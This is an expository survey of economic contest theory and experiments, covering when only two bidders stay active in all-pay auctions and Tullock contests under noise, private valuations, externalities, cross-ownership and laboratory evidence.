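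When noise becomes small, the number of active bidders rises to at least two. *The Power of Passivity* proved that beyond some finite α, every contestant either sometimes bids close to the second-highest valuation or always bids zero. If bidder 3 has a lower valuation than bidder 2, it cannot afford to bid that much, so it drops out. Earlier work had shown this only in the limit as noise vanishes. The new result holds even when the biggest spender can still lose, but it doesn't give a formula for how large α must be.

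A simulated example in the same paper suggests that the third contestant may stay out even when noise is not very small. Three equal contestants compete for a prize worth 1, with α = 8.12. In one equilibrium, two of them randomise among bids of 0.628, 0.313 and zero, and the third always bids zero. At that level of noise, a lead equal to a tenth of the prize's value wins a two-way contest only 69% of the time. Other equilibria usually exist when contestants are equal, so the example does not show that the third must stay out.

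The paper leaves open whether contestants also split so sharply in Tullock contests. The bound derived above excludes a clearly weaker bidder when r is high, but it does not cover equally strong bidders. For three or more contestants who dislike risk, the paper reports that attempts to prove the split and to find a counterexample both failed.

### Why the type of noise matters

The two rules agree when noise is small but disagree when it is large. For valuations of 10, 8 and 6, adding noise to a Tullock contest brings bidder 3 in, while adding it to a Hirshleifer contest keeps bidder 3 out and eventually removes the other two as well. Knowing that a contest is very noisy is therefore not enough to tell whether more or fewer than two contestants will be active.

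The difference comes from how much a small bid achieves when others spend little. Under the Tullock rule, a bidder facing total spending of 0.01 can get a 50% chance of winning by bidding 0.01, so someone always wants to spend. Under the Hirshleifer rule with α = 0.5, the same bid raises the bidder's chance by about a tenth of a percentage point, which isn't worth the cost unless the bidder values the prize highly.

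Raising all valuations by the same proportion also affects the two contests differently. In a Tullock contest, if all valuations rise by a quarter, every bid rises by a quarter and the same bidders remain active. In the Hirshleifer contest with α = 0.4, the same increase takes the valuations from 10, 8 and 6 to 12.5, 10 and 7.5. Bidder 1's valuation now exceeds the participation threshold of 10, so bidder 1 begins to spend, while the other two still spend nothing.

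Which rule fits better depends largely on whether a contestant can win without spending. A firm that does no research will not make the discovery, so the Tullock rule is the more natural starting point for a research race. An incumbent politician or a defending army may win without any new effort, which is closer to Hirshleifer's rule. But if a research project needs a certain scale before it has much chance of success, r is probably above 1, and with valuations of 10, 8 and 6, an r of only 1.09 is enough to keep the third firm out.

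## When strengths are private

The two-bidder result assumes that every bidder knows every valuation. Real contestants usually know their own strength better than their rivals'. A firm, for example, knows how productive its own laboratory is but can only estimate the productivity of a competitor's. Economists model this by drawing each bidder's valuation from a probability distribution. All bidders know the distributions and the number of bidders, but each sees only its own valuation.

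Suppose two bidders each have a valuation between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. In equilibrium, a bidder with valuation v bids v²/20, so a bidder with a valuation of 6 bids 1.8. It beats any rival with a valuation below 6, so it wins 60% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 6 − 1.8 = 1.8. If it bid 3.2, as a bidder with a valuation of 8 does, it would win 80% of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to 1.6. Its expected payoff would also be 1.6 if it bid 0.8.

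In this equilibrium, each bidder has one best bid for each valuation, which rises with the valuation, so nobody randomises. Rivals still can't predict the bid, because they don't know the valuation. This fills a gap in the theory of known valuations, where bidder 2 has no reason to choose its bids with exactly the probabilities the equilibrium requires.

### Two unequal bidders

Amann and Leininger (1996) proved in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information* that there is exactly one equilibrium when two bidders' valuations come from different distributions. They paired each valuation of bidder 1 with the valuation at which bidder 2 makes the same bid. The bidders' highest possible valuations must be paired with each other, since neither bidder needs to bid more than the other's highest bid. They then derived the remaining pairs by working down from there.

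Suppose bidder 1's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and bidder 2's anything from 0 to 8. The highest bid either makes is 4.44. With a valuation of 8, bidder 2 bids 4.44 but bidder 1 bids 2.97, because bidder 1 faces a weaker rival. Bidder 2 makes a positive bid whenever its valuation is above zero, and it wins 44% of the time.

In other cases the weaker bidder stays out when its valuation is low. In an example from Amann and Leininger, valuations lie between 0 and 1 and average 5/6 for bidder 1 and 2/3 for bidder 2. Bidder 2 bids zero if its valuation is 3/8 or less, which happens 14% of the time. Amann and Leininger show that both bidders always bid only if the average of 1/v, where v is a bidder's valuation, is the same for both or infinite for both. If the prize is rescaled to be worth 1 to each bidder, 1/v is the bidder's cost per unit of effort. This cost averages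 1.25 for bidder 1 and 2 for bidder 2 in the example, so bidder 2 sometimes stays out.

A bidder with only a few possible valuations still randomises to some extent. Szech (2011), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Two Types*, solved the case of two bidders with two possible valuations each. Suppose bidder 1's valuation is 10 or 8 with equal probability, while bidder 2's is 6 with 80% probability and 3 with 20%. By Szech's formulas, bidder 2 always bids zero when its valuation is 3. When its valuation is 6, it bids zero 16% of the time and randomises otherwise.

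As uncertainty about valuations shrinks, bids approach the equilibrium for known valuations. Amann and Leininger consider two bidders, each with a valuation that is at most v with probability v^n, so a large n puts nearly all valuations close to 1. Each bids n/(n + 1) times v^(n + 1). If n is 99, the average valuation is 0.99. A bidder with a valuation of 0.99 bids 0.36, and one with a valuation of 0.999 bids 0.90. Small differences in valuation thus spread the bids over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, much as randomising would. Amann and Leininger proved that the bids approach an even spread whenever both valuations tend to 1. Their proof doesn't cover cases where the two bidders' valuations tend to different limits.

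### How spending responds to a stronger rival

Hillman and Riley explain low spending on lobbying by showing that, when valuations are known, total spending falls as bidder 1's valuation rises relative to bidder 2's. This prediction can fail when there is a little uncertainty about valuations.

Private valuations can reverse this effect. If each bidder's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, total spending averages 2.67. Raising bidder 1's maximum valuation to 10 increases the total to 2.95. Bidder 1's average spending rises from 1.33 to 1.59, because higher valuations lead it to bid more. Bidder 2's rises slightly, from 1.33 to 1.37. It bids less when its valuation is low and more when it is high.

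Kirkegaard proved that when one of two equal bidders becomes slightly stronger, both spend more, however little private information there is. Kirkegaard therefore calls the case of known valuations a "knife-edge". The proof assumes that the distributions of the two bidders' valuations have the same shape and extend down to zero.

The reversal matters less when bidders have a good idea of each other's valuations and the gap between them is large. Suppose each valuation is v or less with probability (v/m)^10, where m is the bidder's maximum. Valuations then average 91% of the maximum. When both maximums are 8, total spending averages 6.93. A slight rise in bidder 1's maximum increases the total, but a rise to 10 reduces it to 6.64. Hillman and Riley's explanation can therefore still apply when contestants are clearly unequal and know roughly how strong their rivals are.

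### When a third bidder never bids

With three or more unequal bidders, one of them may bid zero whatever its valuation. Parreiras and Rubinchik (2010), in *Contests with three or more heterogeneous agents*, found that this can happen when players differ in their distributions of valuations and their attitudes to risk. They also found that a player may follow an all-or-nothing strategy, bidding either zero or a substantial amount. Neither can happen in the equilibria they study when there are only two players, or when all players are identical before they learn their valuations.

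Bidder 3 never bids if no bid would be worthwhile even at its highest possible valuation. Suppose again that bidder 1's valuation is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and bidder 2's from 0 to 8. If they compete alone, a bid of x beats both of them with probability x/4.44. A third bidder with valuation v would therefore expect to earn v·x/4.44 − x, which is positive only if v is above 4.44. So bidder 3 never bids if its maximum valuation is 4.44 or less, but must sometimes bid if its maximum is higher.

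When the maximum valuations are m1 and m2, the threshold is m1m2/(m1 + m2). This is the same formula as in the Tullock contest with r = 1, with maximum valuations in place of known ones. If the three bidders' maximums are 10, 8 and 6, bidder 3 bids 0.05 with a valuation of 3, 1.50 with a valuation of 5 and 5.11 with a valuation of 6. The bidders win 49%, 36% and 15% of the time, as they would in that Tullock contest with known valuations of 10, 8 and 6. The highest bid still wins, but no bidder knows whose bid will be highest, so bidder 3 can gain from bidding.

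In *Ex ante heterogeneity in all-pay many-player auctions with Pareto distribution of costs*, Parreiras and Rubinchik studied a wider family of cases, in which unit costs follow a Pareto distribution. Everyone knows each player's minimum cost, but the actual cost may be much higher. The equilibrium is unique, and players whose minimum is relatively high never bid. If costs are restated as valuations, a bidder whose highest possible valuation is m has a valuation of v or less with probability (v/m)^a, and a larger a means less uncertainty.

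The table gives the threshold for bidder 3 when bidders 1 and 2 have maximum valuations of 10 and 8:

| Uncertainty | Average valuation as a share of the maximum | How often bidder 2 bids zero if bidder 3 is out | Bidder 3 never bids if its maximum is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 (evenly spread) | 50% | never | 4.44 |
| a = 2 | 67% | 4% | 5.87 |
| a = 10 | 91% | 17% | 7.53 |
| None (known valuations) | 100% | 20% | 8 |

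A bidder 3 with a maximum of 6 is active in the first two cases and stays out in the last two. The two-bidder result can therefore hold under some uncertainty if bidder 3 is clearly weaker than bidder 2, but it is less likely to hold when the two are nearly equal. For example, a bidder 3 with a maximum of 7.9 never bids when valuations are known, but sometimes does when a is 10.

When valuations are private, bidders who are clearly weak even at their best still stay out, but more than two bidders can compete. Suppose ten bidders draw their valuations independently and uniformly between 0 and 10. Their valuations will almost certainly all differ, yet all ten make positive bids, because each could turn out to be the strongest. Most of these bids are tiny, so counting positive bids would greatly overstate how many bidders had a serious chance. A bidder with a valuation of 5 bids less than 0.01,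 while one with a valuation of 9 bids 3.14.

Private information also means that a rule meant to help weak contestants can drive one of them out. *Preferential Treatment may Hurt* (Kirkegaard, 2010) considers a strong, a weak and a very weak contestant, and handicaps the strong one. The weak contestant may respond by bidding more aggressively. The very weak contestant then faces less competition from the strong contestant but more from the weak one, and may drop out. This happens only if the very weak contestant's cost function has the right curvature, so it is not a general tendency. In the corresponding contest with known strengths, such a handicap never harms the weaker contestants.

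### Tullock contests with private valuations

In a Tullock contest with known valuations and r = 1, a bidder takes part if its valuation exceeds total spending. When valuations are private, it can only estimate that total. Gallice (2014), in *Rent-seeking contests with private valuations*, assumes that players know only their own valuation, the average valuation in the population and the number of players, n. A player then spends a positive amount if its valuation is greater than

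((n − 1)/n)² × the average valuation.

The threshold is 25% of the average valuation with two players, about 44% with three and 81% with ten. It never reaches the average, so players with above-average valuations always enter, but weaker ones may stay out when they have many rivals.

In Gallice's example, the average is 16 and four players have valuations of 36, 25, 16 and 9. They spend 9, 6, 3 and 0, respectively. If they knew one another's valuations, the same three would take part, but the third would spend only about 0.6.

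The third player makes a mistake by spending 3. It expects to win a quarter of the time because it assumes that all its rivals are average, but two of them are stronger, so it wins only one time in six. Its expected winnings are 2.67, less than it spends. Some error is unavoidable when rivals' valuations are hidden, but the players in Gallice's model also ignore how much those valuations might vary. The entry rule therefore describes a rough way of reasoning rather than a full equilibrium.

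Uncertainty about rivals' total spending makes entry more attractive. Suppose a bidder's rivals will spend either 2 or 8 in total, with equal probability. A small amount of spending x then wins with probability of about ½(x/2 + x/8), or x/3.2. The bidder should enter if its valuation exceeds 3.2, even though its rivals spend 5 on average. Compared with that average, low spending by rivals raises its chance of winning by more than high spending lowers it.

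Contests with private strengths are hard to solve fully. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, explains that no single number summarizes what a player in a Tullock contest needs to know about its rivals. Some of the solutions economists have found are numerical and cover at most four players.

### When contestants can watch one another quit

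In a war of attrition, contestants pay for as long as they stay in, and they can see when a rival leaves. An example is two firms losing money in a market that can support only one. In *The Generalized War of Attrition*, Klemperer and Bulow (1999) studied N + K firms with private valuations competing for N prizes. In what they call a natural oligopoly, the K − 1 firms with the lowest valuations drop out at once, so exactly two firms remain when there is one prize.

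*Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) explains the mechanism for firms that draw their valuations from the same distribution and follow the same strategy. Suppose three firms remain and the weakest plans to quit on the tenth day if both rivals are still there. By the ninth day, it has almost no chance of winning, because both rivals would have to quit before the tenth. If only one quit, the firm would still be the weaker of the remaining two. It would do better to leave then and save the last day's costs. The same argument applies to the ninth day and every day before it, so the firm leaves immediately.

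This reasoning no longer applies once two firms remain. The next exit decides the contest, so waiting a little longer brings a real chance of the prize. Each firm stays until waiting longer costs more than that chance is worth. Firms with lower valuations leave first, so the last two are the strongest, even though nobody knew at the start who they were.

The immediate exit occurs only in the limit. Levin notes that no equilibrium exists in which all firms use the same strategy if leaving ends a firm's costs completely. In the model, firms that have quit therefore keep paying a fraction of the usual cost until the contest ends, and the limit is reached as that fraction approaches zero. Suppose three firms have valuations uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and pay 1 per unit of time. If firms that have quit still pay half, the three-way stage lasts 1/24 of a unit on average and the two-way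 stage 1/4. If they pay a hundredth, the three-way stage shrinks to 1/1200 and the two-way stage stays at 1/4.

A firm has no reason to quit quickly if quitting doesn't stop its losses. In Klemperer and Bulow's example, firms compete to set an industry standard, and all of them lose money until the industry chooses a standard. When each firm gives up then doesn't depend on the number of surplus competitors or on what the others do.

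In the war of attrition, private valuations help select the two strongest firms. When valuations are known, there are many equilibria, and the stronger contestant may not be the favourite. Levin gives an example in which two players value the prize at 5 and 10, and the weaker one wins two times in three. The weaker player quits more slowly because each player's rate of quitting must keep the other indifferent between staying and leaving.

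Unlike in a war of attrition, bidders in a sealed-bid all-pay auction must commit their money before they see what their rivals do, so a third bidder may have good reason to take part. In the earlier example with maximum valuations of 10, 8 and 6, a bidder 3 with a valuation of 5 bids 1.50 and wins 35% of the time. In a war of attrition, a firm in that position would see that both rivals were still competing and leave before spending much. Firms that must fund a research programme before they learn what their rivals have spent are closer to the sealed-bid auction, while firms that run losses openly and can close at any time are closer to the war of attrition.

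## When bidders care which rival wins

In the contests described so far, a losing bidder doesn't care who wins, but real losers often do. Boosey and Brown, in *Network Contest Games*, give the example of the Boston Red Sox, a baseball team that might much prefer a star player to sign with San Diego than with the New York Yankees, who play in Boston's division. Economists call these effects identity-dependent externalities, meaning gains or losses to a loser that depend on who wins. They can also be positive, as when a neighbourhood that fails to get a new public facility still benefits because the facility goes next door. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti introduced the idea for ordinary auctions in a 1996 paper on how to sell nuclear weapons.

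### How bidder 3 comes in

Suppose three bidders value a prize at 10, 8 and 6, and bidder 3 also loses 4 whenever bidder 1 wins, perhaps because bidder 1 would use the prize to take bidder 3's customers. If bidders 1 and 2 bid as in the two-bidder result, bidder 1 wins 60% of the time, so bidder 3 loses 2.4 on average by staying out. By bidding just over 8, bidder 3 would win for certain and lose about 2. Bidder 3 would therefore rather bid, so the two-bidder outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

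Only a high bid helps bidder 3. If it bid 4, it would lose 3.8 on average, because it would pay 4 and bidder 1 would still win 40% of the time.

In one equilibrium, bidder 3 takes bidder 2's place. Beating bidder 1 is worth 10 to bidder 3, since it gains a prize worth 6 and avoids a loss of 4. Bidders 1 and 3 then compete as equals, each drawing its bid uniformly from 0 to 10 and winning half the time. Bidder 2 stays out because it would have to bid 10 to be sure of winning, and the prize is worth only 8 to it.

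Bidder 3's expected payoff in this equilibrium is −4, the same as if it let bidder 1 win every time. Its expected loss would be only 2.4 if bidders 1 and 2 competed without it, but if they bid expecting it to stay out, bidder 3 would want to outbid them.

### The condition for two active bidders

Klose and Kovenock (2014), in *The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information and Identity-Dependent Externalities*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition for an equilibrium with only two active bidders. Such a condition follows from the strategies in the two-bidder result, once reach is redefined to depend on the rival. Let vii be what bidder i gets from winning and vij what it gets if bidder j wins, before subtracting its bid. Its reach against j is

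rij = vii − vij,

the most it would pay to win for certain rather than let j win for certain. In the example, bidder 3's reach is 10 against bidder 1 and 6 against bidder 2.

Suppose only bidders i and j are active, and rij is at least as large as rji. They bid as in the two-bidder result, with rij and rji in place of v1 and v2. Bidder j then wins with probability pj = rji/(2rij), and bidder i with probability pi = 1 − pj. This is an equilibrium exactly when every other bidder k satisfies

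pi·rki + pj·rkj ≤ rji.

The left side is what k would gain, on average, by taking the prize from whichever of the two would otherwise win it. The right side is the highest bid either of them makes, which is what k would have to pay to be sure of winning. So two bidders can be the only ones who compete if no outsider would pay their top bid to replace the winner.

Each extra unit that k bids costs the same but adds more to its expected gain than the previous unit did. So if k can't profit from the top bid, it can't profit from a smaller one, and we only need to check the top bid.

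Without externalities, k's reach is the same against every rival, so the condition only requires that k's valuation be no higher than the second-highest. If bidder 3 loses an amount e when bidder 1 wins, the condition for bidders 1 and 2 becomes 6 + 0.6e ≤ 8. Bidder 3 therefore stays out as long as e is at most about 3.33.

This also explains why Klose and Kovenock found that the standard equilibrium survives small externalities. When bidders 2 and 3 have valuations of 8 and 6, bidder 3's valuation is 2 too low for it to want to enter, and a small externality doesn't make up the difference. How small the externality has to be depends on that difference. If bidder 3's valuation is 7.9, a loss of 0.17 is enough to make it enter, so the result is fragile here too when two bidders nearly tie for second place.

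### Different payoffs for identical bidders

The condition shows whether a particular pair can compete alone, but more than one pair may satisfy it. With valuations of 10, 8 and 6, the possible pairs are:

| Bidder 3's loss if bidder 1 wins | Pairs that can compete alone in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| less than 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 to 3.33 | 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 |
| more than 3.33 | 1 and 3 |

If the loss is 3, the expected payoffs are 2, 0 and −1.8 when bidders 1 and 2 compete, and 1, 0 and −3 when bidders 1 and 3 do. Klose and Kovenock point out that Siegel's payoff theorem, which fixes each bidder's expected payoff, doesn't extend to auctions with these externalities. His argument relies on a bidder who bids zero and loses getting zero. Here, that bidder's payoff depends on who wins, and therefore on which equilibrium the others play.

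Two identical bidders can earn different amounts in the same equilibrium. *Extremism Drives Out Moderation* (Klose and Kovenock, 2012) uses an example from Bruce Linster with two allies and an outsider. The prize is worth 100 to each bidder, and each ally gets 50 if the other ally wins. In one equilibrium, one ally stays out while the other competes with the outsider. In another, all three are active, and each ally bids zero about 40% of the time.

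| Bidder | Average spending, one ally out | Expected payoff, one ally out | Average spending, all active | Expected payoff, all active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally A | 50 | 0 | 21.8 | 15.7 |
| Ally B | 0 | 25 | 21.8 | 15.7 |
| Outsider | 50 | 0 | 34.3 | 15.7 |

When ally B stays out, it collects 50 half the time without spending anything, while ally A competes and expects no profit. Each ally would prefer that the other compete, and the model doesn't determine which one does.

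### How radicals drive out centrists

The same paper applies these ideas to political conflict. Suppose three parties each spend money to get their own platform adopted, and the biggest spender always succeeds. The left and right parties each value their own platform at 100, the centre's at 50 and the opposite party's at 25. The centre party values its own platform at 100 and either of the others at 50. The left and right parties then have a reach of 75 against each other, while every reach involving the centre is 50.

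Klose and Kovenock call a bidder a radical if it belongs to every pair with the largest reach, and a centrist otherwise. Here the left and right parties are radicals. In the only equilibrium, each radical bids a random amount, spread evenly between 0 and 75, and the centre party bids nothing. The centre would have to bid 75 to be certain of winning, but would gain only 50 from the win. Neither radical can drop out in equilibrium, because the other two parties would then bid at most 50, and the absent radical would gain more than 50 on average by outbidding them.

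The centre's platform would give the three parties the highest combined value, 200 against 175, but it is never adopted. The radicals also do worse by competing. Each expects 25 after paying its bid, but would get 50 if the radicals conceded to the centre and nobody spent anything.

However many centrists there are, there is still an equilibrium in which they all stay out, as long as each decides alone and has a smaller reach than the radicals have against each other. But if two centrists wanted the same platform and pooled their money, they would together gain 100 from a certain win at a cost of 75, so they would enter. Klose and Kovenock contrast their result with an earlier model by Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray, in which members of a group share the effort equally and larger groups have lower costs, so the centre can outspend the radicals per head.

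The result also requires that any two bidders have the same reach against each other and that the centrist have no large cost advantage. In the example, the centre party would enter if it could raise money at less than two thirds of the radicals' cost.

With only one radical, centrists may take part. In the earlier example, the outsider is the lone radical and its two allied opponents are centrists. The radical is active in every equilibrium. One centrist may stay out, and in the equilibrium where both centrists are active, the radical spends more than either of them.

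If the parties' spending bought lottery tickets instead, as in a Tullock contest with r = 1, the centre would compete:

| Party | Average spending, all-pay auction | Chance of winning, all-pay auction | Spending, lottery | Chance of winning, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each radical | 37.5 | 50% | 16 | 40% |
| Centre | 0 | 0 | 8 | 20% |

The lottery bids are the same as in an ordinary lottery where the radicals value the prize at 66.7, the centre values it at 50 and nobody cares which rival wins. The centre takes part because 50 exceeds the total spending of 40. Kovenock, Song and Trevisan (2026) proved in *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests* that a class of three-player lotteries with these externalities has an equivalent lottery without them. An all-pay auction may have no such equivalent. For example, when bidder 3's loss was 3, the auction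 had two equilibria with different payoffs, which cannot happen in a standard all-pay auction.

Not everyone always competes in a lottery, though. Boosey and Brown study networks in which a win also affects the winner's neighbours. If the benefit to neighbours is large enough, the best-connected players may spend nothing and rely on a neighbour to win. If a win harms neighbours, the best-connected players spend more than those at the edge of the network.

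### Owning part of a rival

A firm that owns shares in a competitor gains when that competitor wins. Konrad (2005), in *Silent Interests and All-Pay Auctions*, studied minority stakes that give the owner no control over the other firm's bids. Such a stake weakens the owner's incentive to beat that rival, but not its incentive to beat anyone else.

Suppose three firms value a contract at 10, 8 and 6, and firm 2 buys 10% of firm 1. If firm 1 wins, firm 2 receives a tenth of firm 1's value for the contract, or 1. The most firm 2 would bid to beat firm 1 (its reach against firm 1) therefore falls from 8 to 7. Firm 2 also bears a tenth of firm 1's bid, but it does so whoever wins. Firms 1 and 2 still compete, and firm 3 still stays out. Firm 1's expected profit rises from 2 to 3 because firm 2 bids less.

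A larger stake changes who competes. Once firm 2 owns more than 20% of firm 1, its reach against firm 1 is below 6, and firm 3 would enter if only the other two were bidding. With a stake above about 29%, there is an equilibrium in which firm 2 drops out and firms 1 and 3 compete:

| Firm 2's stake in firm 1 | Active firms | Firm 1's chance of winning | Firm 1's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
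| none | 1 and 2 | 60% | 2 |
| 10% | 1 and 2 | 65% | 3 |
| 30% | 1 and 3 | 70% | 4 |

With the 30% stake, firm 2 receives 1.2 on average without bidding. With a stake between 20% and 29%, all three firms must be active in any equilibrium. Firm 2 is then willing to lose to firm 1 but would still bid up to 8 to stop firm 3. Konrad found it difficult to work out the strategies in this range, but showed that firms 1 and 2 together earn at least 4, compared with 2 when neither owns part of the other.

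A stake in a rival can also lead the strongest firm to stay out of the contest. Suppose the valuations are 10, 9.5 and 8, and firm 1 owns 40% of firm 2. In equilibrium, firms 2 and 3 compete, and firm 2 expects a profit of 1.5, of which firm 1 receives 0.6. Firm 1 could win for certain by bidding just over 8, but it would then expect only about 0.4 after bearing its share of firm 2's losing bid. Without the stake, firm 1 would have competed with firm 2 and expected a profit of 0.5.

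Konrad compares this with the politician who bars the strongest lobbyist to make the contest more even. Firm 1 stays out to make the contest less even. Firms 2 and 3 are less evenly matched than firms 1 and 2, so average spending falls from 9.26 to 7.37, and firm 1 receives part of the saving through its shares.

Ownership stakes involving a firm that would stay out anyway have no such effect. If firm 1 buys part of firm 3, or firm 3 buys part of firm 1, the two-bidder strategies are still an equilibrium.

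The firms' gain may come with a loss of efficiency. When firm 1 stays out, the contract never goes to the firm that values it most. When firm 2 buys 10% of firm 1 in the earlier example, firm 1 wins more often, and the average value of the contract to its winner rises from 9.2 to 9.3. With a 30% stake, the average falls to 8.8 because firm 3 sometimes wins. Konrad suggests that competition authorities may want to treat a strong firm's stake in a weaker rival differently from a weak firm's stake in a stronger one.

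## What bidders do in the laboratory

In the laboratory, the third-strongest bidder usually stays out of an all-pay auction. Few experiments test this directly, because most use equal bidders, only two bidders or private valuations. In the closest test, *Exclusion in the all-pay auction*, Fehr and Schmid (2017) gave three bidders valuations of 30, 16 and 15 points, or 51, 16 and 15, and told everyone the valuations.

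The 144 subjects, all students, each played 50 rounds. A computer formed new groups of three in every round and assigned the valuations at random, so everyone played every role. It also barred the strongest bidder from about half the auctions and announced this before anyone bid. Subjects saw the winning bid after each round. The table covers the auctions in which all three could bid.

| Valuation | Predicted share of auctions with a positive bid | Observed share | Predicted average bid | Observed average bid |
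|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 8 | 13.74 |
| 16 | 53% | 28% | 4.27 | 2.36 |
| 15 | 0 | 24% | 0 | 1.71 |
| 51 | 100% | over 99% | 8 | 15.07 |
| 16 | 31% | 32% | 2.51 | 2.15 |
| 15 | 0 | 22% | 0 | 1.09 |

Bidder 3 made a positive bid in nearly a quarter of the auctions. In 8% of them, all three bid, which should never happen. But bidder 3 won only about 5% of the time when bidder 1's valuation was 30, and 3% when it was 51.

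In theory, bidder 2 competes and bidder 3 stays out, but subjects in the two roles behaved much alike. With valuations of 30, 16 and 15, bidder 2 bid only occasionally, about half as often as predicted, and bidder 3 bid almost as often as bidder 2. Bidder 1 won 88% of these auctions instead of the predicted 73%.

Bidder 3 loses little by mistakenly entering when the two weaker valuations are as close as 16 and 15, but bidder 3 also entered when the gap was wider. Fehr and Schmid ran two more treatments with 72 students, in which the valuations changed every round. The valuations averaged 35.3, 16 and 14.7 in the first treatment and 30.9, 17.9 and 13 in the second. Over the two treatments, bidder 3 bid in 29% of auctions and bidder 2 in 36%. Bidder 3's average bid was 2.67 in the first treatment and still 2.18 in the second. The first figure is less reliable because a programming mistake gave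 the two weaker bidders equal valuations in a fifth of that treatment's cases, and theory allows both to bid when they tie.

### How the strongest bidder changes the contest

Bidder 1 should have spread its bids evenly between 0 and 16. Instead, it bid 16 or more in 63% of auctions when its valuation was 30, and in 74% when it was 51. Such a bid always wins if no rival bids more than its own valuation. Some rivals did, so bidder 1 lost about 6% of the auctions in which it bid 16 or more. With a valuation of 30, it earned an average of 11.0 points from these bids, compared with 14.9 from lower positive bids. With a valuation of 51, the averages were 30.4 and 35.9.

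Against an opponent like this, bidder 2 has as little reason to bid as bidder 3. When bidder 1's valuation was 30, bidder 3's positive bids averaged 7.1 and won 20% of the time, for an average loss of about 4 points per bid. Bidder 2's positive bids averaged 8.4 and won 26% of the time, and the average loss was similar. Ten points were worth one euro and only ten of the 50 rounds counted towards earnings, so each positive bid cost a subject about 8 cents on average. Fehr and Schmid suggest that the losses may have been too small to change anyone's behaviour.

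The weaker bidders did respond to bidder 1's presence. When bidder 1 was barred, bidder 3's average bid rose from 1.71 to 6.49 in one treatment and from 1.09 to 5.45 in the other, close to the predicted 7.03. Total spending fell from 18.3 to 14.5 when bidder 1's valuation was 51, because the others could not make up for the loss of its heavy bids, and hardly changed when the valuation was 30. The theory predicted an increase, as in Baye and colleagues' lobbying model.

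The share of safe bids fell by about 0.3 percentage points per round as subjects gained experience. Subjects who had bid high as weak bidders in the first 20 rounds were more likely to make safe bids later as the strongest bidder, perhaps because they expected others to behave as they had. Fehr and Schmid give no time trend for bidder 3's entry, so the 24% could reflect a lasting habit or an early mistake that subjects later corrected. Rentschler and Turocy (2015), in *Highly Competitive Contests*, report that when valuations are known, overspending is strongest in the early rounds.

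### Other contests in which weak players should drop out

Davis and Reilly (1998), in *Do too many cooks always spoil the stew?*, compared all-pay auctions with lotteries and added a buyer who could bid to defend the rent. As predicted, contestants wasted more in the all-pay auctions, and the buyer reduced the waste. However, total waste consistently exceeded the prediction. Fehr and Schmid note that the strongest bidder overspent in this experiment too.

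Contestants can also become unequal during a contest. Zou and Cai, in *Group Size Effect in Sequential Multi-battle Contests*, had groups of three or six compete for 1,000 tokens, which went to the first player to win two battles. Each battle was an all-pay auction. In theory, the losers of the first battle should give up, because a loser who won the second would only draw level with the leader, and neither could then expect a profit. The leader could therefore win the second battle with a bid of 1. In groups of three, the losers instead bid 254 on average in the second battle, and the leader bid 344. Only 46% of the contests ended after that battle, although in theory all of them should have.

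The same subjects also played the game with lottery battles, which are Tullock contests with r = 1. If two players have each won a battle, they should spend 500 between them in the third. A player without a win should drop out, because winning the third battle would gain only a place in a three-way lottery, worth 111 after costs and well below the participation threshold of 500. In groups of three, such players still spent 164 on average, almost the same as the 159 they spent in the all-pay version. They may have kept spending partly because they had already paid for earlier battles and did not want to waste the money.

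Some evidence suggests that weak contestants consider the type of contest when deciding whether to enter. Fehr and Schmid describe an experiment by Cason, Masters and Sheremeta in which an all-pay auction attracted mainly high-ability contestants, while a contest that divided the prize in proportion to performance attracted low-ability ones as well. When the prize is divided this way, a small effort earns a small but certain return, similar to the expected return on a lottery ticket.

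Bidders overspend and drop out even when they are equally strong. Gneezy and Smorodinsky ran ten rounds with groups of 4, 8 and 12 equal bidders. Average bids fell as the groups grew, as Zou and Cai report, but stayed well above the equilibrium level. Many subjects in such auctions bid either nothing or nearly the full value of the prize. In the two-stage contests of *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), about 10% of total bids exceeded the prize, and zero bids were more common than predicted. A zero bid from bidder 3 is therefore weak evidence that the subject has worked out the two-bidder result.

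Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta's 2015 survey of contest experiments describes a discouragement effect, in which the weaker player cuts back because trying to beat the stronger one is unprofitable, and the stronger player may then cut back too. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, object that inequality raises total effort in some standard models and lowers it in others. In one of their examples, the stronger player's effort rises by more than the weaker player's falls. Their objection concerns total effort in two-player contests with fixed bids, so it does not affect the prediction about bidder 3.

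### Why the third bidder enters

Bidder 3 may make mistakes. *Rent Seeking with Bounded Rationality* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 1998) models an all-pay auction in which bidders are more likely to choose better bids but don't always choose the best one. In its logit equilibrium, the probability of a bid is proportional to e^(expected payoff/μ), where μ measures noise. Each bidder's expected payoffs depend on how often the others make each bid, including bids made in error. As μ shrinks toward zero, errors disappear. Fehr and Schmid note that this model can explain why bidders together spend too much.

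Suppose the valuations are 10, 8 and 6, bidders 1 and 2 follow their usual strategies, and bidder 3 must choose among bids of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Bidder 3's expected payoffs from these bids are 0, −1.4, −2.2, −2.4 and −2.0. Under logit choice with μ = 1, bidder 3 makes a positive bid 37% of the time. If its valuation rises to 7.9, the share rises to 63%, mostly because a bid of 8 now loses only 0.1. In a full logit equilibrium, the other two bidders would also make errors, so the numbers would differ. With noisy choices, bidder 3 therefore enters more often when the expected loss from entering is smaller. The excess entry that Riyanto and colleagues found in contests with crossing costs fits this pattern.

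Noise also helps to explain spending in lotteries. Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014), in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, found that logit-choice models account well for overspending in groups of different sizes. But noise does not explain everything in the all-pay experiments. Bidder 3 bid exactly zero about three quarters of the time. Random errors would rarely produce that bid, because subjects could bid to three decimal places. Bidder 1 also chose safe bids most often, even though these earned less on average than lower bids.

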